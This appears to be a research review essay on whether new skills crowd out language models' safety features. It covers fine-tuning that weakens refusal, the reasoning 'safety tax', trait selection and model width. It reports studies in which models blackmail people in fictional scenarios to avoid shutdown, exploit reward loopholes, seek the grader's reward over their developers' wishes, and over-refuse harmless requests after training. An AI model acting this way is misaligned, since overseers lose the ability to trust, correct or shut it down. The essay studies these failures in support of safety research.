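Harmful compliance tended to be higher when fine-tuning had moved the weights further from their starting point. Kim and colleagues kept the weights closer by repeatedly averaging the new ones with earlier ones during training, and harmful compliance fell to 2.7% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 3.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. LoRA also weakened refusal less than full fine-tuning did.

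This helps explain the very high figures from Guo and colleagues. For full fine-tuning, they used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 20 examples, while the official Llama 2 recipe uses 0.00002 and batches of 128. Qi and colleagues described the higher rate as aggressive. Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs used yet another learning rate and batch size, so the difference between 75.4% and 2.4% isn't due to LoRA alone.

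But fine-tuning settings can't be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues followed the official recipe, and Llama 2's rate of harmful answers still rose to 16.1%. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the model still answered 49% of a set of jailbreak prompts under the better settings, compared with 57.5% under the original ones. It also answered fewer harmless prompts (75%, down from 80%), so part of the improvement may have come from greater caution towards all requests.

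### When harmfulness directions turn

Large weight changes can also rotate the directions that a model uses to represent harm. The clearest evidence comes from training on harmful data, which, unlike the harmless training above, rewards harmful answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this rotation in five models that can write code. The models' harmfulness directions rotated by 54.4 degrees on average, and by 69 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B and 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B.

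If later layers kept reading along the original direction, they would pick up about 58% of the signal after a turn of 54.4 degrees and 31% after a turn of 72 degrees, even if the signal's strength hadn't changed. Errors in estimating the directions probably account for only a small part of the angle. When the training included refusals of eight harmful prompts and kept the start of the model's responses close to the original, the average turn was 20.4 degrees.

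After fine-tuning, the models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Tian and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of three of the fine-tuned models. In the late layers, these probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as often as probes on the original models did. Yet the same three models answered at least 97% of the harmful requests in one test. Together, these results are consistent with readout misalignment, although, as in other probe studies, differences in wording between the harmful and harmless requests may explain some of the probes' success.

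The models could still refuse requests. In a separate test, the five models refused an average of 59% of harmless requests, up from 4% before the harmful training. They had become worse at refusing the right requests. Neither a stronger tendency to answer nor the loss of a general refusal feature would explain this.

Tian and colleagues also selected neurons whose activity had helped distinguish harmful requests in the original models. Between 44% and 55% of them became less active. This is weak evidence that safety features faded, because random changes would also make about half of them less active.

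As Llama 3.1 8B trained on the ten harmful examples in *RefusalGuard*, its activations on harmful requests also aligned less and less with the original refusal directions. *RefusalGuard* argues that general forgetting can't fully explain this. If training on harmless data also rotates the refusal directions, the effect may well be smaller, because harmless data doesn't reward harmful answers.

### Fast loss and easy recovery

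The speed at which refusal weakens is strong evidence against crowding out as the main cause. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 25 updates on everyday instructions removed most refusals from chat models that could already follow such instructions. So few updates could hardly have added enough features to fill a layer with 4,096 dimensions. They might have strengthened existing features and made refusal weaker by comparison, but then further training should have weakened it more. Instead, with full fine-tuning, Llama complied with a slightly smaller share of harmful requests after 5,000 examples than after 100.

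That comparison is flawed because Llama lost nearly all its measurable general knowledge in the longer run. It may have become less able to give harmful answers even if it refused less often, so the levelling off could hide further damage to refusal.

Refusals also returned quickly. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance down to 0% in both model families, and after training on 5,000, fifty were enough. The loss of general knowledge was much harder to reverse. In the Llama model with 256 further refusals, the general knowledge score rose only from 30.6% after the longer full fine-tuning run to 32.7% after the fifty safety examples.

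Ten examples can't teach a model to recognise every type of harmful request in the test, so it must still have had features for recognising them. Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without any training, by starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this lowered harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 further refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000. The phrase gave the models no new information about which requests were harmful. But it would make almost any language model more likely to continue with a refusal, so the drop doesn't show that an intact refusal signal remained in the models.

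Easy recovery doesn't prove that the original refusal features survived, because the researchers retrained the models without restricting which layers could change. Training a model that had never had safety training on the same ten examples would help settle this. If that model needed many more examples to reach the same refusal rate, the fine-tuned models must have kept more than the ability to recognise harm.

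The recovered models may also refuse too much, since Guo and colleagues didn't test whether they refuse harmless requests. General test scores mostly changed little during recovery. But in the two models recovered with about 10,000 further refusals, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 66% to 56% in Llama and from 79% to 66% in Qwen after the longer full fine-tuning runs. We might expect losses like these if restoring refusal took room back from other skills, but a tendency to answer "no" more often would also produce them.

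Crowding out remains more plausible for Llama's slower loss of refusals under LoRA, which Guo and colleagues attribute to small weight changes that add up over a longer run. Refusals would weaken gradually if new features were slowly displacing those for refusal, but also if each example made the model more inclined to answer. Fifty safety examples restored refusals here too, and general test scores stayed about the same or improved slightly, so there is no sign that this displaced other abilities. Alpaca is also a poor test of the effect of learning new skills, since 5,000 everyday instructions don't teach a chat model fifty times as many skills as 100 do.

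## What training on many skills does to safety behaviour

Reasoning training is a stronger test of crowding out than training on everyday instructions. It teaches a model to work through problems in a long chain of thought, which can raise its scores in mathematics and science by tens of points. Developers often follow it with more safety training, so researchers can measure how much safety a model loses as it learns to reason and how much reasoning ability it loses as it relearns safety.

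### Reasoning training and refusal

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured both losses in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1, LIMO, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. They compared them with Qwen's ordinary chat model. They measured reasoning with GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. For safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful requests and had a moderation model judge the answers.

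They then fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long chains of thought.

| Stage | s1.1: GPQA / harmful compliance | DeepSeek: GPQA / harmful compliance | LIMO: GPQA / harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40% / 16.7% | 40% / 16.7% | 40% / 16.7% |
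| After reasoning training | 59% / 60.4% | 56% / 50.7% | 49% / 29.5% |
| After DirectRefusal | 35% / 0.8% | 40% / 6.3% | 35% / 1.2% |
| After SafeChain | 52% / 30.8% | 55% / 42.1% | 41% / 30.5% |

All three reasoning models answered more harmful requests than the chat model did, and the models better at science answered more of them. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but three models are too few to establish it. Some of the requests may also have been mild, since the example Huang and colleagues discuss asks for a Spanish swear word.

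The small amount of training involved makes crowding out a less likely explanation. s1.1 learned to reason from only about 1,000 worked solutions, yet its harmful compliance rate was more than three times the chat model's. The DeepSeek model learned from about 800,000 examples and had a lower rate than s1.1. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek lists the Qwen base model as its starting point, and that model had no chat training to lose. But a thousand solutions seem more likely to have taught Qwen when to use abilities it already had than to have filled its layers with new features.

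### The cost of restoring safety

Both safety datasets lowered the GPQA score of every model, a loss that Huang and colleagues call the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a training method to avoid it, defines the tax as

safety tax = max(0, R₀ − R)

R₀ is the model's reasoning score just before safety training, and R is its score afterwards. For s1.1 on GPQA, the tax (R₀ − R) was 23 points with DirectRefusal and 7 with SafeChain.

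*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to work on an "alignment tax" by Askell and colleagues in 2021, before reasoning models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. Merging adds no dimensions to a layer, so the part of the tax it removed can't have come from a lack of room.

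Under the crowding-out hypothesis, a full layer has no spare capacity, so new reasoning features weaken refusal by taking capacity from it, and strengthening refusal again weakens reasoning in the same way. But shared weights could cause both losses even in a layer with spare capacity.

Some results don't look like safety taking room from other skills. After SafeChain training, LIMO's GPQA score fell by eight points, but the model answered slightly more harmful requests than before. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1 solved only 49% of the problems in a standard maths test, compared with 92% before and 65% for the Qwen chat model. Refusal seems to need only a handful of directions, so making room for it shouldn't erase more than the whole gain from reasoning training.

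The safety training may have been too harsh. Huang and colleagues changed all the weights, using the same high learning rate as Guo and colleagues. Every DirectRefusal example also contains the same brief thought, so s1.1 may have learned to think briefly about everything, including maths. Brief thinking can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how often the models refused harmless questions, so a model could have lost marks by refusing exam questions rather than by reasoning less well.

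Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. SafeChain also improved safety less here, lowering harmful compliance only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### When safety and skill data are mixed

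Huang and colleagues trained their models on reasoning first and safety second. Mixing the two kinds of data would be a better test of crowding out. If the trade-off between reasoning and safety arises because a layer has no room left, mixing might lead to a better compromise but couldn't remove the trade-off. If it arises because later training overwrites what earlier training built, mixing should remove most of it, since the model keeps training on both.

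The experiment by Perin and colleagues supports overwriting rather than crowding out, since a few safety examples preserved refusals with almost no loss of maths accuracy. But the experiment involved only one modest skill, solving maths word problems.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested mixing at OpenAI in a more realistic setting. Their training data was mostly standard reinforcement learning tasks, with a small share of conversations that reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power but no trait data. The model with trait data did better on 44 of 53 alignment benchmarks, including tests of honesty, deception and cheating on tasks. Using trait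 data only from health conversations also improved results outside health.

A small share of safety data mixed into ordinary skill training can therefore have a broad effect. The reported gains are in alignment and health, so they don't show how much mathematical or coding ability a model loses in exchange. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b but found much weaker effects on two newer models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and that the models had less room to improve.

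In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents had to improve safety scores without lowering general ability much. The best methods reduced all ten problems while largely preserving ability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Because the agents searched for methods that preserve ability, the results don't show how much ability is usually lost in safety training, but the loss can't be the same for every method.

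Finished models can also combine strong reasoning with reliable refusal. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models, and the three safest were all reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a version of Qwen3-Next. The gpt-oss models have layers of 2,880 dimensions, compared with 5,120 in the Qwen models that Huang and colleagues tested. This isn't a controlled comparison, because OpenAI's safety training was probably much more thorough than 1,000 examples, but it makes it unlikely that a layer with 5,120 dimensions has too little room for both reasoning and refusal.

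### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Whether a new skill displaces earlier ones may depend more on how the model learns it than on how much capacity it takes up. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier abilities.

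The proposed explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's answers on the new task from those it would have given before. Suppose a model solves a type of problem correctly with method A 60% of the time and with method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 30%. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own correct answers more likely, whichever method they use. Ideally, the model ends up using A about 86% of the time and B about 14%, which keeps the original ratio. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that all use B pushes the model towards using B every time.

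Both versions now solve every problem, but one has moved much further from the original model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence. One form of it averages ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is about 0.36 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 2.3 for the other.

To test the explanation, Pari and colleagues trained a small network to label images of digits as odd or even. They accepted any odd digit as the label for an odd image and any even digit for an even one, so the task had many equally good solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on the solution closest to the network's original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to protect earlier abilities because it tends to find solutions close to the original behaviour, and supervised training can do the same with the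 right data.

If two training methods bring a model to the same skill level and one causes much more forgetting, the extra forgetting wasn't needed to store the skill. This is evidence against crowding out as the cause of the extra forgetting, unless the two methods store the skill with very different numbers of features. However, Pari and colleagues measured general abilities but not refusals of harmful requests, which might behave differently.

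The distinction still matters for the safety tax, because all three reasoning models in that study learned by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Their loss of refusals may be typical of that method. They may also have picked up the habits of whichever model wrote the solutions. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a Gemini model had picked up two odd behaviours from supervised fine-tuning: confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviours remained when the prompts were dropped from the training data, but disappeared when a different model wrote the answers.

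The solutions used to train s1.1 came from DeepSeek-R1, which Huang and colleagues describe as having poor safety. Although the solutions were about maths and science, s1.1 could have learned to comply with harmful requests from R1's style of answering. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* similarly reports that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may systematically weaken safety.

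### Selection of traits

Reinforcement learning can also weaken safety by rewarding something else. Any trait that is more common among high-scoring answers will spread, whether or not the grader checks for it. This effect, called selection, is the main alternative to crowding out as an explanation for weakened safety in large training runs.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes selection with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let z be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the answer's reward. If training changes the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, the share of answers with the trait changes by

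Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average reward, and the covariance measures how strongly reward and trait go together. (The full equation has another term for changes that selection doesn't cause.) For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers to coding tasks use a hidden shortcut, and these answers get an average reward of 0.9, while honest attempts get 0.5. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.064, and the average reward is 0.58. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives about 0.11, so one round of training increases the share of shortcuts from 20% to about 31%.

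In a toy model with a fixed list of possible answers, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* rewarded only answer quality and added a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively, closely following the equation. If none of the answers had the trait, nothing changed.

That last result matters for refusal. A model that trains only on maths problems almost never refuses one, so selection has hardly any refusals to act on. If training weakens its refusals anyway, the cause must be something that affects both maths problems and requests it should refuse, such as a general readiness to finish any task. Training is more likely to affect honesty directly, because a model working on a hard coding task can often either admit failure or hide it. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*,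 models trained on four tasks with built-in loopholes, such as a measure of success that they could tamper with, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

The number of skills a model is trained on may also affect which traits training selects for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, even if its developers or users want something else.

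A simplified calculation shows why variety has this effect. Suppose each unit of training on a task multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeds there by e (about 2.7), and a model gets ten units. If all ten are on one task, a trick that works only on that task and a general strategy both grow by a factor of e¹⁰, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the ten units cover ten different tasks, each trick gets one unit and grows by a factor of e, while the general strategy still gets all ten. Its advantage over each trick grows by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100. It could start 1,000 times rarer than each trick and still end up eight times as common.

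This assumes that the general strategy earns as much reward as each trick and that practice on one task fully carries over to the others. A more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at first.

The number of skills is therefore of limited use as a test of crowding out. If each added skill makes a model less safe, new features might be taking up room, or the extra variety might be selecting for reward-seeking. The studies of large training runs above can't distinguish these explanations. Huang and colleagues compared models whose training data differed in both source and amount, while Jagadeesh and colleagues held computing power fixed but changed the share of trait data instead of the number of skills. A direct experiment would spread the same total training over five, fifty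 or five hundred skills.

### Honesty and the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that its grader rewards a certain feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used the feature:

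grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

For example, if the copies use compact loops in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership instead would have a negative gap. Setting the two authorities against each other helps rule out the explanation that the model was simply trained on a lot of text about compact loops.

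The gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the articles set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model hadn't become more obedient in general. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

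Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whatever it had learned about the grader. The late checkpoint was far more honest when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty than when it had learned that it rewards finishing the task by any means.

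If new skills had crowded out the features behind honesty, the late checkpoint should have been less honest in both cases. Instead, it could still act honestly and did so more often when it expected a reward. The invented documents describe agents admitting failure, so they might have helped restore a weakened habit. But the same amount of fine-tuning on the opposite documents produced the opposite behaviour, which fits selection much better.

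It isn't clear how general the result is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was probably much shorter and less varied than o3's, in which case the theory would predict a smaller effect. Alternatively, something specific to the o3 run may have caused the original result.

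### Safety training that carries over, and safety training that doesn't

A model can also seem to lose its safety because new skills put it in situations that its safety training never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the misbehaviour of Anthropic's Claude 4 models to this. The models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats, but in these scenarios they were agents with access to tools such as email. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety training made the models improve faster on the scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the training requests.

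A gap in what safety training covers can cause harm even if no safety feature is crowded out. The model may refuse harmful requests in chats as reliably as before and still misbehave as an agent. Researchers who compare only average safety scores before and after agent training could confuse such a gap with crowding out, especially if they add agent tasks to the test at the same time.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of safety training carry over to very different situations. They used three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the model also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on 85 million tokens of these examples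 lowered it to about 1%.

Training on three million tokens of a different kind of data worked as well as training on those 85 million. The data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model has no tools in these conversations and no incentive to misbehave. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on the scenarios. In separate experiments, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

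Such large effects from so little data would be surprising if models were severely short of room for safety features, but they don't show that the features survive long training in other skills. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but its tasks targeted harmlessness, so the training kept rewarding the behaviour. It is more relevant that the documents' benefits survived supervised fine-tuning on general data, most of it ordinary uses such as maths and coding.

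Safety training may rarely carry over broadly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt also did little outside its own examples, and who had to try many datasets to find the ones that worked. Poor generalisation means the training never produced the right behaviour in some situations, whereas crowding out means the model had the behaviour and lost it. Telling these apart requires testing the model in the same situations before and after it learns the new skills.

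### Telling selection from crowding out

The clearest test would add skills for which safe and unsafe behaviour earn the same reward. In a set of coding tasks, for example, the grader could give a model that honestly reports failure the same score as one that hides it. Honesty would then not affect reward, so selection alone should leave it about the same however many skills the model learns. Crowding out should still weaken it, because the new features would take up room whether or not honesty affected reward.

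Researchers could also use the Price equation to make predictions during an ordinary training run. At each checkpoint, they would sample answers to the training tasks and calculate the covariance between reward and traits such as honesty. If selection is causing honesty to decline, it should fall fastest when the covariance is most negative, and it should recover if the developers change the grader. If crowding out is the cause, honesty should instead decline as its features lose capacity. Rewarding honesty could still restore it, but in a full layer some other ability should get worse.

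The method of Højmark and colleagues could serve as a third test, and it would work on finished models. If a model behaves safely once it believes that the grader rewards safety, its safety features still work. If it misbehaves whatever it believes about the grader, those features may have been crowded out, or the model might never have learned what to do in that situation. To rule out the second explanation, researchers would need to test the model on requests that an earlier checkpoint handled safely.

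## Whether larger models lose less

If safety features lose capacity because layers run out of room, wider layers should protect them. Larger models usually have wider layers, so they should lose fewer refusals than small models after the same further training. But they also tend to have more layers, more pretraining data and different safety training, any of which could also reduce the loss.

### Why overlap falls as layers widen

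When features far outnumber a layer's m dimensions, random feature directions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. By the Welch bound, no arrangement can make this average much lower. Doubling the layer's width therefore roughly halves the average, unless training bunches the features together.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this to explain why larger language models predict text better. They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it. If only feature j is active, the reading of another feature, i, is off by about wᵢ · wⱼ, which adds (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to the squared error. If squared overlaps average 1/m, the error from interference should also be proportional to 1/m.

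The researchers tested this with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, using weight decay to control how many features the networks stored. When the networks stored all of them, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for three very different distributions of feature frequency. When the networks stored only the most common features, most of the loss came from the missing ones, and how it fell as dimensions increased depended on how common the missing features were.

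Width may help rare features in a different way, by increasing the number of features a layer can store well. In smaller toy networks with m dimensions, roughly the m²/2 most frequent features had long arrows with small overlaps, and the rest had shorter arrows that overlapped more. If the same rule held in a language model, a layer with 2,048 dimensions could store about 2.1 million features well, and one with 4,096 could store about 8.4 million. A feature for a specific danger that ranked five-millionth in frequency would then be stored well only in the wider layer. This extrapolates a long way from networks with 1,000 features, but it suggests looking for the benefits of width in how models handle rare dangers instead of in average refusal rates.

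### The fit to open language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, from about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its arrow from the output layer, which turns the last activations into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap between these arrows fell roughly as 1/m. Separately, they fitted the models' loss with the formula

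L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model's size. The best fit was α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Random token arrows would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so finding that value doesn't show that interference causes the loss. The wider models were also deeper and had more parameters. In DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew roughly as m^2.52, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as the number of parameters to the power of −0.35. Any cause that reduced loss at that rate would give a width exponent of about 0.88, whether or not it involved overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers probably also contribute a loss that depends on depth.

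Shi and colleagues point out that measurements at the output layer don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. This matters for refusal because researchers usually find refusal directions in earlier layers, where features represent much more than individual tokens.

### Larger models may also store more features

Wider layers give each feature more room only if the number of features grows more slowly than the width. If the number of features stays fixed, doubling the width can double their average capacity. If it grew with the square of the width, as the number of well-stored features did in the toy networks, doubling the width would halve their average capacity. Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders needed more latents for larger models, which suggests that the number of features grows with model size, but the finding doesn't establish how fast.

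The interference on a single input has a typical size of √(k/m) when k features are active in random directions in a model of width m. Doubling the width reduces this by about 29% if k stays the same. If k also doubles, the interference doesn't change. The loss in the toy networks was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features. It is hard to use SAEs to measure how k changes with size in real models, because researchers largely set the number of active latents themselves.

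### Forgetting in image networks of different sizes

The best-known evidence that larger models forget less comes from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained networks of several sizes on about 14 million images. They then trained each network to distinguish five kinds of object, followed by five others. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

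Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much the networks' activations for different classes overlapped, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular. Overlap fell with size in the pretrained networks, but in networks trained from scratch, neither overlap nor forgetting clearly fell as size increased. Pretraining itself also reduced overlap. In one network, the average was 0.47 with pretraining and 0.91 without it.

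The larger networks had less overlap and forgot less, as crowding out predicts, but width can't explain all of this. The vision transformers increased in both depth and width, from 4 layers of width 256 to 12 layers of width 768. The researchers also tested ResNets, an older type of image network, that differed only in depth, and the deeper ones forgot less too.

Later studies varied width more directly. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that increasing width reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. Wenger and colleagues replied that the benefit disappears with longer training. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), Graldi, Breccia and colleagues explained the disagreement by proposing that width helps only when it makes the network's features change less.

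To show this, they widened small image networks in two ways, which differ in how the learning rate and output size change with width. Under the first, activations change less during training as the network gets wider, while under the second they change by a similar amount at any width. Forgetting declined with width only under the first. Longer training would remove this benefit because it gives even a wide network time to change its features.

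If a lack of room had caused the forgetting, extra width should have helped in both cases. Graldi and colleagues also worked out that an infinitely wide network would still forget if its features kept changing, even though it could never run out of room. These networks were trained from scratch on simple image tasks, so a pretrained language model might behave differently. Still, the result means that a wide model forgetting less than a narrow one isn't enough to show that the narrow one was crowded.

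### Forgetting in language models

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) varies how many parameters LoRA trains in a single model, Llama 2 7B Chat. The model's width never changes, so the results don't show whether larger models forget less. Forgetting grew with the number of trained parameters and the number of training steps. It was closely tied to how well the model had learned the new data, so training fewer parameters reduced forgetting mainly by reducing learning.

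The study also shows that test scores can hide changes in a model. After 200 updates on general instructions, the model's accuracy on difficult reasoning questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave a different answer from the original model on 32.8% of them. Kalajdzievski therefore measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's outputs. Measuring forgetting by the drop in test scores can also make larger models look more forgetful, because they have more knowledge to lose. This might partly explain why Luo and colleagues, whom Kalajdzievski cites, found worse forgetting in larger models.

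Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did vary model size. They trained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on separate subjects such as code, law and mathematics. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on the original pretraining data, and found that it closely followed

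forgetting = A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of new data and p is the share of pretraining data mixed into fine-tuning. The other letters are constants fitted for each subject. For code from GitHub, α is 0.61, so the part of forgetting that depends on size is about 56% smaller in the largest model than in the 334-million-parameter model.

Both models have 24 layers, and the larger is twice as wide. Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between old and new tasks, while large ones can learn a new task and retain most of what they learned before. This is close to the crowding-out hypothesis. But the larger model had also trained on three times as much text, so it may have learned the old material better.

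Their results for mixed data are harder to explain by a lack of room. For GitHub, B is about 1,500, so mixing in 1% pretraining data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 16 times larger. This didn't worsen performance on the new data, as it should have if the small models had lacked room for both old and new material. However, crowding out a few rare safety features would barely change a model's loss on ordinary web text, so it could still have happened.

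The benefit of size may disappear among larger models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three had to lose a substantial part of their earlier performance to become accurate on the new task. The trade-off was essentially the same at every size, even though the largest model's layers are 2.5 times as wide as the smallest's.

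### Refusal after the same fine-tuning

None of these experiments measured refusal, which can fail while general abilities remain. *RefusalGuard* reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because these models come from different families, a difference between them could reflect their original safety training as easily as their size. The same problem affects the comparison between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained on everyday instructions.

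When Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on harmful answers, average harmfulness on their five-point scale rose by 0.54 points in the smallest model and 0.82 in the largest. The larger models started out safer, but all three ended at about the same level. Extra width didn't protect the larger models here, though this training rewards harmful answers directly, and larger models may have learned from it more effectively. The pattern could differ with harmless fine-tuning.

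### Safety scores by size

Many more studies compare the safety of finished models without training them further. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, grouped the results into nine scores, and averaged those into an overall score. They found that within model families, this score rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. They suggest that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles.

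The separate scores don't support this explanation. Higher is better in every column of the table. The harmful content score measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids toxic text. The factual reliability score is based on tests of knowledge, consistency and faithfulness to a source.

| Model | Overall | Avoiding harmful content | Resisting jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests | Factual reliability |
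|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 94.8 | 54.5 | 69.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.4 | 85.2 | 98.6 | 78.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 93.8 | 53.5 | 84.3 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 93.2 | 49.2 | 90.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 92.7 | 48.0 | 94.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 97.0 | 67.6 | 81.9 | 46.9 |
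| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 96.6 | 55.4 | 90.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 94.1 | 47.8 | 94.0 | 72.1 |

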